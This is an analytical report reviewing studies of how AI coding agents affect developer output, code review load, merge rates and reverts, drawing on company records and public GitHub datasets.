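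The study's largest figure, a 741% rise in lines of code, is for interactive agents, as IT Brew correctly reported. The figures that usually appear beside it, 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases, are also for interactive agents. Some news reports attributed the 741% rise to the wrong tools. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) credited autonomous, asynchronous agents, and Quartz (2026) credited "the latest AI coding tools". LeadDev's version wrongly implies that the study measured how much unattended work ends up in released software.

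### What the averages hide

The percentages describe the average developer's change, which can differ greatly from the change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. Demirer and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to know what a typical adopter experiences.

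The total amount of code matters more for review. Demirer and colleagues divided adopters of agents into ten groups by earlier output. The group with the highest earlier output raised its commits by about 12% and its pull requests by 9%, while its lines of code fell slightly and its releases did not clearly change. In the lowest group, lines of code rose more than a hundredfold, but from a very small base. The people who already write most of a project's code are therefore probably not sending its reviewers eight times as much.

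The decline from code to releases appears in most of the other groups, so a few extreme cases don't explain it. But the most productive developers' code output barely rose, so there was little extra code for review to hold up. This weakens the case for a review bottleneck among the developers whose pull requests probably take up most of the reviewers' time. Demirer and colleagues ran this breakdown only for interactive agents, and the results could differ for background agents.

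### Where the elasticity comes from

The estimate of 0.25 is based only on people who started using GitHub's autocomplete in 2022. Demirer and colleagues chose autocomplete because it affects only the writing of code, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages in between. Agents affect several stages at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each stage limited the gain.

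They took the 228% rise in lines of code as A, applied the formula five times in a row, and chose the values of θ and σ that best matched the rises measured at the other five stages. The fitted formula gives increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The fit is reasonable, although fitting two parameters to five points is not a demanding test. The largest miss is at pull requests, where the measured gain is little more than half the predicted one.

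When Demirer and colleagues applied the same values to interactive agents, as if those agents only wrote code, the formula greatly underestimated the gains at the middle stages. For background agents, its prediction was about right for commits but much too low for pull requests. The researchers interpret both results as signs that agents help directly at later stages. That is plausible, especially for an agent that opens pull requests itself, but it also means nobody has estimated σ for agents.

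No one has estimated it for review either. The calculation assumes the same θ and σ at every stage, so 0.25 is a kind of average over everything that happens between typing a line and publishing a version, and pull request review is only one part of that. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and describe the result as suggestive evidence about the real production process.

The Docker figures raise a further doubt about how much of autocomplete's measured effect comes from the tool itself. Demirer and colleagues included Docker to check whether developers simply adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool appear to raise productivity. Docker's effects are small compared with those of interactive agents, which is good evidence that agents do raise coding activity. But its effect on files, pull requests and releases is slightly larger than autocomplete's,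 and it shrinks between code and releases in much the same way.

One explanation is that Docker also makes developers more productive and that the gains run into the same human limits, which would support the model. Another is that busy periods on GitHub always produce many changed lines but only a few more releases, whatever tool the developer has just adopted. In that case, some of the fading that determines σ is unrelated to AI or review. The study can't separate the two explanations.

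### Whether review is what holds releases back

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks after the code is written, including pull request review. But they inferred this from what they observed at the start and end of the process. They did not record how long pull requests waited, how many comments they received or whether anyone read them.

Part of the gap may come from how the study counted releases. For each week, it counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the previous 12 weeks published at least one release. The count doesn't reflect how much each release contains, so if a project publishes on the first of every month, agents could triple the number of improvements in each version without changing it. The release comparison also left out developers whose projects had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. It included only about 3,000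 Codex adopters, while the commit comparison included about 41,000.

Agents may also write longer code for the same result. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could inflate the figures for lines and files, but argue that it shouldn't affect commits, pull requests or releases. They also checked that commits had not become smaller after adoption, which would have inflated their number. These are good answers for the later stages, but it remains unclear how much of the steepest drop, from 741% more lines to 109% more commits, reflects needed work rather than longer code.

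A real delay may have a cause other than review. A team may need a week to test a new version on different devices, or may have finished a feature and still be deciding whether customers want it. Agents also make it easy to start projects that nobody intends to publish. If a developer spends an evening building a program to sort her holiday photos, she adds thousands of lines of code that faster review would not turn into a release.

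Many people in the study probably didn't routinely have a colleague review their code. The comparison of pull requests covered only about 12,000 of the 41,000 Codex adopters, because it excluded anyone who had opened none on public projects in the weeks before adoption. The others may have used pull requests at work, where Demirer and colleagues couldn't see them. On their public projects, they were more likely limited by their own time and judgement than by a colleague's review.

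App stores provide some evidence for the low-value explanation. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

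These apps had already passed whatever review they received, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain why they didn't find users. Many may be poor or unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues point out that people also have limited attention, so good new apps could go unnoticed when so many arrive at once. In either case, reviewing pull requests faster would not have helped much.

Most of the study's other checks concern whether the tools raise coding activity, and they are fairly convincing on that question, but they don't test why releases lag behind. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and the effects lasted for the full 30 weeks. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, as one would expect if the tool was responsible.

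The sample also poorly represents the teams where review matters most. It covers only public projects, so it leaves out most company software, where a second person's approval is more often compulsory. When Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, they found that they had identified 24% of the people using Copilot's background agent, because the others used it only on private projects. They saw about 73% of the identified users' agent use. They could not measure software quality directly, and their data end in early 2026. The paper had not been peer reviewed when they released it.

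A study of merged changes, which reflect review more directly than releases do, is more optimistic. According to Journal du Net's *+39% de productivité*, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 companies that used Cursor's agent with eight that did not, between October 2024 and May 2025. Merges rose by 39% once the agent became the default way of generating code, and the revert rate did not change. Reviewers at these companies evidently did not block the extra work, though they may have read it less closely. The comparison group was small, and nearly all of the period came before the large vendors released background agents.

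Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard provide more direct support for a review bottleneck, using data on the review process at more than 700 companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49% after companies introduced agents, while the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

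## What happened to code review inside companies

When engineers open more pull requests than their colleagues can read, their company can let changes wait, move more people to review, accept a lighter reading of each change, or let software approve some of them. The 49% rise in time to merge that Fiona Chen and James Stratton found measures only the first response, waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents all four at one company.

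### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a target of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI coding tools. He and colleagues consider these conditions unusually favourable, so they treat the gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

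The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests the company labelled AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company therefore reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

That comparison can't show how much of the rise came from AI, since the target itself or a busy season might also have raised output. Comparing AI users with non-users would be no better, because the early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. The researchers instead measured how each developer's output changed after she started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If a developer opens 30% more pull requests after starting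 and those colleagues open 10% more, the 10% presumably reflects something that affected everyone, so the researchers would attribute roughly the other 20 points to AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. "Staggered" means that developers started at different times, which helps to separate the effect of starting from anything that happened to the whole company on one date.

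The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' did. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But if developers tended to start using AI just as they decided to work longer hours, the estimate would be too high. In the researchers' preferred model, developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they adopted AI, and about 46% more once they used it as heavily as they did by April 2026. Estimates of the average effect after adoption are all positive, but they range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest ones could be due to chance.

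The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also opened more than twice as many pull requests for new features. Reviewers therefore had more pull requests to read, and the typical one was longer. Engineers who maintain the company's older code probably faced less of the increase, because adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically doubtful 12% in older ones.

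### How the company got through the extra reviews

The staggered design applies mainly to the number of pull requests. The company-wide review figures are simpler comparisons over time, so they show what changed but don't prove that AI caused all of it.

By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

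Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. He and colleagues distinguish substantive reviews, which include at least one human-written comment, from silent approvals, which include none. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

These are shares of a total that tripled, so they can mislead about how much reviewing people did. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Applying the reported shares gives roughly these numbers:

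| Most thorough human review | Of 100 pull requests, before | Of 310 pull requests, after | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 145 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 100 | 9 times |

By this estimate, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell by almost half. The increase would be closer to a third if measured from the peak before the target, when about 48% of merged pull requests received substantive review. The figures for individual reviewers also suggest an increase, since the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and there were more reviewers.

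In Demirer and colleagues' production model, review time limits useful output. At this company, the number of review comments, which take time to write, grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. Only silent approvals and merges without human review, which can take almost no time, kept up with the volume of code.

A reviewer who approves a change silently may still have read it. They may have read 20 lines carefully and had nothing to say, or an automated reviewer may already have raised the small points. Silent approvals were also the most common outcome before the target. In one of the study's regressions, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests was clearly higher after June 2025, which suggests that people wrote more on the changes they did discuss. But the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, and the typical change became almost twice as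 long. To read everything as closely as before, reviewers would have had to spend much more of their week on it, and the study didn't record their hours.

Overall waiting times did not fully reflect this. Before volume rose, nine in ten merged pull requests with a substantive review were merged within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, partly because the company had begun to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A manager who watched only the overall figure might have thought that reviewers had caught up, even though they were commenting on a much smaller share of the changes.

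### Merge rates, reverts and quick fixes

He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in code quality, but their measures would miss many kinds of fault, so the company may still have merged more bad code.

They call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Because the volume of pull requests also tripled, roughly five times as many went unmerged. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, authors may have abandoned more, or some may still have been open when the data ended. The merge rate is weak evidence about quality because a team can keep it steady by lowering its standards.

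Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge. As AI use grew, the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. AI-authored pull requests were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This doesn't show that AI-written code was reverted less often, because it only measures who wrote the reverts.

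The researchers looked for smaller repairs by checking whether the developer responsible for a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened after about 45% of changes, and the rate was about 5 percentage points higher after AI-authored ones. But developers were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature in the week after an AI-authored change. The researchers conclude that these developers were busier in general, not especially busy with repairs.

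Suppose the code behind the online shop's wrong delivery date had passed this company's review. Customers might not complain until three weeks later, after the study's longer window of 14 days had closed. By then other code might depend on the faulty function, so a developer would correct it with a new change instead of a revert. The study also counted only fixes by the original author, so it would miss a colleague's fix even on the third day. If nobody traced the complaints to the code, there would be no fix to count. Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses most of the damage from code that works but is hard to change later.

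Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than any other type. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers can't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones. They also don't compare later problems in changes that received comments with those in changes that were approved without comment or had no human review. This comparison would test more directly whether lighter review let faults through, although reviewers probably comment most on the riskiest changes, which would make the result hard to interpret.

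### Why AI-authored changes took longer to review

AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge, after adjustment for size, author and month. They received about 9% more human comments, went through no more rounds of revision and were just as likely to receive a human review. Reviewers were therefore not less careful with AI-authored changes than with others, and the decline in human review seems to have affected both kinds.

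He et al. interpret the extra 20% as the bottleneck expected when writing speeds up and reviewing doesn't. This explanation is incomplete because both kinds of change went to the same busy reviewers in the same months. Reviewers may need longer to understand code that its nominal author can't fully explain. Authors with several other changes under way may also take longer to answer comments, and the measure includes that wait. The AI-labeled tasks may also be harder in ways that adjusting for size doesn't capture. The longer waits for substantive review across the whole company are better evidence of a general bottleneck.

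### Interactive and background agents in the same figures

Developers at this company mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, and in-house agents arrived only near the end of the study. The company labels a change as AI-authored whether the developer followed every edit or left the tool running and came back an hour later, so the study can't show whether reviewers treat unattended work differently. It does show how review changes when AI raises the volume of code, as background agents also do.

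The difference could matter a great deal when a colleague approves a change without comment. That approval is a second, lighter check on code from an interactive session, but it is the only human check on a background agent's change that the requester hasn't read.

The company's target for merged pull requests may also have affected review, since everyone there knew management was counting them. The researchers make a good case that developers didn't split their work to raise the count, but reviewers could still have helped colleagues reach the target by approving quickly. The data don't separate the effect of this pressure from that of volume.

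### More than 700 companies

Chen and Stratton's study is much broader, and its agents are closer to background agents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they separated assistants, which help complete code that people mostly write, from agents, which write and submit code on their own from a prompt. They analysed 300 million work events, such as commits and pull requests, from 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work. Like He and colleagues, they used a difference-in-differences design, but they compared companies instead of individual developers.

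The number of pull requests rose by 23% after companies introduced agents, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, so each reviewer's load would have risen by about 8%, far less than the doubling at the company with the target. Even so, the average time from submission to merge rose by half.

The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to the body of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The body also reports a 35% rise in comments per pull request, but the summary at the top of the article gives the rise in comments as 49%. A French account, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports an increase of 3.45 days, which is 49% of 7.03, so the 49% refers to time. A few pull requests that sat untouched for months could account for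 much of the increase in the average.

The accounts also conflict over whether quality suffered. TechRadar reports that AI-generated code needs substantially more corrections, which probably refers to the near doubling in the share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes. Jellyfish wrote that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering", but its post described a preliminary version of the paper that covered 500 companies, and didn't explain how the researchers had measured quality. Jellyfish also has an interest in good news about tools its customers have bought. In the same post, it wrote that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster, but the later version of the study found the opposite.

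The two claims about quality can both be true if one is about code as submitted and the other is about code as merged. Reviewers who send back twice as many changes may be keeping the merged code as good as it was by spending more time on review. Or they may have become stricter with AI-written code, in which case more requests for changes don't show that the code is worse.

Automated reviewers may explain much of the 35% rise in comments per pull request, which seems to contradict the thinner reviews that He and colleagues found. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% rise includes AI comments, and there were almost none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. With 23% more pull requests, people would have written about a quarter more comments in total. This calculation is rough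 because the two percentages may not cover the same period, but it suggests that reviewers at these companies also did more work in total without giving each change much more attention.

Most of these companies relied on automated review much less than the company with the target did. According to the French account, AI agents did 10.8% of all reviews, though UA.News describes the figure as a share of pull requests. Their limited use of automated review may partly explain the long delays, since any shortage of reviewers lengthens the queue when most changes still wait for a person to review them.

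### Waiting times and merge rates for agent pull requests

Neither study reports how long an agent's own pull requests wait compared with a person's. LinearB publishes that comparison, but it sells software for managing pull requests and measuring teams, as well as remedies for slow review, so it benefits when slow review looks like a big problem.

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. *AI in software development*, LinearB's summary of the data, reports that agent pull requests wait 17.6 hours for review, compared with 3.4 hours for work done without AI. LinearB also reports that AI pull requests as a whole wait 4.6 times as long as unassisted ones, but that reviewers go through them twice as fast once they start. Teams merge 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of unassisted ones.

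These results are very different from those at the company with the target:

| AI pull requests compared with others | He and colleagues | LinearB |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before review starts | About 15% longer | 4.6 times as long |
| Time in review | About 20% longer | About half as long |
| Share merged | About the same | 33%, compared with 84% |

Part of the difference comes from the method. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size and adjusted for the author and the month, while LinearB's figures appear to be plain comparisons. If teams give agents mostly minor jobs, reviewers will feel no hurry to start the reviews but will finish them quickly. A short review may also end in a rejection or a careless approval, and LinearB's figures don't separate the two.

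The person behind the change may matter more. A developer who uses Claude Code on her own machine can throw away a bad attempt before anyone sees it. With some background agents, as with Copilot until March 2026, each attempt arrives as a pull request and counts as unmerged if she discards it. Someone who asked for the same fix three times and kept the best version would have a merge rate of 33%, even if reviewers liked everything they saw. A low merge rate therefore partly reflects how easy it is to make another attempt, although each abandoned one may still have taken some of a reviewer's time.

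The long wait could have a similar cause. A developer who has spent two days on a change will usually remind a colleague to review it, but perhaps nobody will do so when a product manager requests a change from an agent and then goes into a meeting. ETN, a Finnish news site, calls this lack of a clear owner a central problem in its report on another LinearB dataset, which covers 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations.

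The gap is much smaller in some of those organisations. The best-performing ones merged 79% of agent pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of human ones, while weaker organisations merged only 37% of agent pull requests. If LinearB chose the best organisations by their merge rates, the figures show only that organisations differ widely, not that good management closes most of the gap. ETN adds that LinearB is introducing a product that gives agents information about code ownership and risk, so the company has a commercial reason to present the gap as fixable.

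Figures from 2025 by Faros, another analytics vendor, still circulate. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, relays that merged pull requests rose by 98%, review time by 91%, pull request size by 154% and bugs by 9%. Background agents had only just arrived in 2025, so these figures are useful mainly as an early sign that review was slowing down while output grew. They are weak evidence of how companies review agents' work now.

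### What engineering leaders and reviewers report

Engineering leaders mostly say that code review has become a bottleneck. Google Cloud wrote that agents had made its own software development much faster, and that the constraint had moved to the people who review, test and integrate the output. IT Brew reported on a GitLab survey of 1,528 practitioners, in which 85% agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. Both Google Cloud and GitLab sell tools for AI-assisted development. The survey also recorded people's impressions, which are weaker evidence than records of how long changes waited.

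*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of reviewers' own experience. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Interviewees described more and larger pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who didn't look after the changes they submitted, which they said could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. These developers didn't work at the company with the target, but their accounts make it more plausible that some of the silent approvals there reflected less careful reading.

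Some of the change was welcome. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said AI tools often fix small faults before a person looks, which leaves more time for larger questions. But 56% also said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 44% said code authors discussed design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Agents make it easy to try out a design by building it, so a reviewer may first see the design when the code is finished.

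Half of the respondents said review had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, and 28% disagreed. This is a loss if it is widespread, since the older studies found that people got much more from code review than bug detection. It could also weaken later reviews, because reviewers who have learned less about the codebase will find it harder to notice when a change conflicts with it.

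The survey had a response rate of only 9%, and developers with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to answer. The questions about how review had changed were answered by 322 people. They were describing AI-assisted code in general, so the results don't separate background agents from interactive ones.

Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded reviewers may have been the first to adopt them. Respondents found it most helpful when their organisation gave review more support and resources, and when authors and tools checked more before a change reached a colleague. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, that authors work through an AI review before they submit a pull request. A developer using a background agent would then spend time on a change she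 had hoped to hand over completely, but she could correct it without taking up a colleague's time.

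## What happened to code review in public repositories

Company review records are usually private, but on a public GitHub project anyone can see who commented on a pull request and who merged it. Much of the research on agent pull requests relies on one collection of these records, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which covers 932,791 pull requests written by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code in 116,211 repositories. For 33,596 of them, it also includes the comments, reviews and commits. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Most studies of review use this smaller set.

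AIDev's main limitation is its age. Data collection stopped on 1 August 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released Codex, so the dataset captures early products and users who were still trying them out.

### How AIDev identifies an agent's work

AIDev relies on traces that each product leaves. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe searching GitHub for branches whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", for pull requests from Devin's own account, and for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The search misses an agent's work if the developer renamed the branch or deleted the line.

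AIDev also mixes background and interactive agents. Anthropic didn't offer cloud sessions until October 2025, so most of the dataset's Claude Code pull requests presumably came from developers running the tool in their own terminals. The smaller set has only 459 of them, so they hardly affect the totals, but they make Claude Code a poor comparison for the other four agents.

Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 65%, so an average over all agents mostly reflects Codex. Codex users could review or discard a diff privately, while Copilot's drafts were public from the start. This difference could affect almost any comparison between the two.

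### How often people reviewed agent pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Only automated reviewers commented on another 23%, leaving 16% with any sign of human involvement.

The pull requests with "no recorded review" may include some that people did review. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev keeps formal verdicts, such as approvals, and comments on particular lines of code in two other tables. A pull request therefore apparently counts as unreviewed if nobody wrote in the general discussion, even if someone read the diff and approved it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell a silent approval from no review.

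The 61% figure also doesn't show whether people treat agents' work differently from other people's work. Duma and colleagues examined this by comparing agent and human pull requests in repositories for which they had both. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from the study's counts.

| Recorded review, same repositories | 9,616 agent pull requests | 5,574 human pull requests |
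|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Automated reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and automated reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people were about as likely to take part in reviewing either kind. The high overall share of agent pull requests without review comes from the other repositories, where 74% had no recorded review and 10% had any review from a person. Many of those projects may have only one active developer, who would have no reason to write review comments. The data include no human pull requests from those repositories, so they can't show whether the agents' work got less attention than a person's would have.

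The content of the comments differed more clearly. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues classed 66% of the comments on agent pull requests as human review, compared with 94% on human pull requests.

"Human review" here means every comment that the classifier didn't label as an instruction to an agent or a message to another automated tool, so it includes "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). The researchers had planned to separate such remarks from real evaluation, but the people labelling the comments disagreed too often. An instruction can also contain a judgement. Someone who tells Copilot to fix the delivery date because it ignores the customer's time zone has clearly read the code, but the classifier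 would probably count the comment as steering rather than review.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests from coding agents, or 22%.

### Newer data on unreviewed merges

Newer records suggest that review of agents' work has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull request histories of projects in another public dataset. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

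Agarwal and colleagues describe this as developers being willing to merge unchecked work at first, then moving to ordinary review. They may be right, but the mix of agents and projects probably changed over the same months. If larger projects with compulsory review started to use agents, the average would improve without anyone becoming more careful. The measure also counts reviews by the developer who gave the agent its task. Most of the improvement seems to come from pull requests that previously had no reviewer, while reviews by anyone other than that developer seem to have grown only modestly.

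The paper cites contrary evidence from Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented on less of it. Both trends could be real, since more projects may require a review while each reviewer gets used to approving. At the company with the productivity target, human review became less common over a similar period, so the public trend may not hold in private repositories.

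### One person for each pull request

In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) counted how many people dealt with each of 25,264 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. The pull requests were from May to July 2025, and all were by Copilot, Codex or Claude Code. They report that in 78.9% of them, one person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it, though their count of 19,488 comes to 77.1%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and nobody changed it.

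It's credible that one person usually handled the whole pull request, but doubtful that so many people reviewed and fixed the code. Every category in the study includes at least one reviewer, even though Duma and colleagues found no comments on most of the same pull requests. The reason seems to be that "reviewer" includes whoever merged or closed the change, so a developer who clicked "merge" without opening the diff would count as having reviewed it.

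Raida and Hou's figure for fixes has a similar problem. Codex had no GitHub identity of its own, so their method may have counted some of its commits as the user's. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that a reviewer had added commits to only 28 of them. For Codex's pull requests, the figure was one in 167.

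Small projects help explain why one-person review was so common. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests over the three months, compared with 5.6 in medium-sized projects and 6.7 in large ones. A few very active repositories account for most of the small-project average, and the typical project of any size had only one or two agent pull requests. One-person review is normal in a project with a single maintainer, but it was also the most common arrangement in large projects, where other people could have reviewed the code.

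Heavier use didn't bring in more reviewers. Raida told Help Net Security, for its article *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that in small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests, most still went through one person. She also reported a merge rate of 81.2% for one-person pull requests and 80.3% for those involving several people. A second reviewer may still make a difference. Work by one person was most often a new feature, while groups most often handled fixes, and a merge rate doesn't measure whether the second person caught a mistake before the merge.

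### Whether the person who set the task counts as a reviewer

When a developer asks an agent for a change and then reads the result, she is reviewing someone else's work if the agent counts as the author, but checking her own if it counts as her tool. The same records can therefore support opposite conclusions, and Agarwal and colleagues show how much the choice matters. The first three rows of the table give their averages across projects for merged pull requests, and the last two add them up under each assumption.

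| Who reviewed the change | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requester (agent) or author (human) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Independent review, if the requester counts | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Independent review, if the requester doesn't count | 25.4% | 48.0% |

There is a case for counting the developer who requested the code as a reviewer. She didn't write it, so she is reading it for the first time, and she knows better than anyone what she wanted. She may also know the project well. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work in the repository.

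A requester can't easily catch a mistake in her own request. If she wrongly told the agent to use the warehouse's clock for delivery dates, code that does so will look right to her. She also wants the task finished. If she is the only reviewer, nobody else learns how the new code works. GitHub takes this view of Copilot's pull requests and doesn't count the requester's approval toward the required number.

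*Reviewing Beyond the Change* includes an example of what a reviewer other than the requester can add. In Phoenix, an open-source project by Arize, an agent changed the documentation on evaluating data. A reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use a different function for large batches, and suggested giving it more prominence. That function was in a project file the agent hadn't touched. The requester might have known this too, but she would probably have asked for the change if she had thought of it.

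The requester's reading therefore seems to be a useful check but not a substitute for independent review. In the average project, merged agent changes received independent review about half as often as merged human changes.

### Which agent changes people merged

Merge rates in AIDev vary more from one agent to another than between agents as a whole and people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) combined AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones from 810 of the same repositories, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. The merge rates in the table are calculated from his counts, which include some pull requests that were still open.

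| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Later revert found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Copilot's discarded attempts were more likely to be recorded than Codex's, so the 40-point gap between them doesn't mean that Codex's code was twice as good.

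Acceptance rates also depend on the kind of task. Across 7,156 AIDev pull requests, people accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of new features, a wider gap than the usual one between agents doing the same kind of work. If two agents both had these rates, but documentation made up 80% of the first agent's work and 20% of the second's, with new features making up the rest, their overall rates would be 79% and 69% solely because the first agent had easier tasks.

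In the same data, Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92%) and new features (73%), and Cursor had the highest for fixes (80%). Devin was the only agent whose acceptance rate rose steadily, by about 0.8 percentage points a week over 32 weeks. The product may have improved, or users may have learned which tasks to give it.

### Why people rejected the rest

Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. They found clear evidence in 35.7% of them that the agent had failed, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons: someone had already made the same change, the discussion had stopped, or the pull request was only a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

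The researchers conclude that agent failure wasn't the main cause of rejection, but their data don't establish this. Agent failures account for slightly more than half of the rejections with a visible reason. They account for 36% of all rejections if none of the unexplained ones were failures, and 69% if all of them were. It is safer to conclude that a rejected pull request is weak evidence of bad code, especially for Devin, whose pull requests were rejected for workflow reasons almost twice as often as for agent failures.

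Many of the pull requests rejected without explanation may be cases of developers discarding their own agent's work. A developer who requested a change and disliked the result would have no reason to explain closing it. But an unexplained rejection can also follow a lot of human effort. Maintainers of Microsoft's Aspire project closed one Copilot pull request without merging it after long discussion, several commits and repeated runs of the automatic checks.

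Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made changes. In 8%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 8% a reviewer added commits. Almost all of these cases involved Copilot or Devin. Reviewers may have been stricter with those two, or Codex users may have asked for revisions privately, before the pull request existed.

### Quality after the merge

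Kraishan found no general excess of security flaws or follow-up work in agents' code, though one would expect some faults to appear later if people merge it with little discussion.

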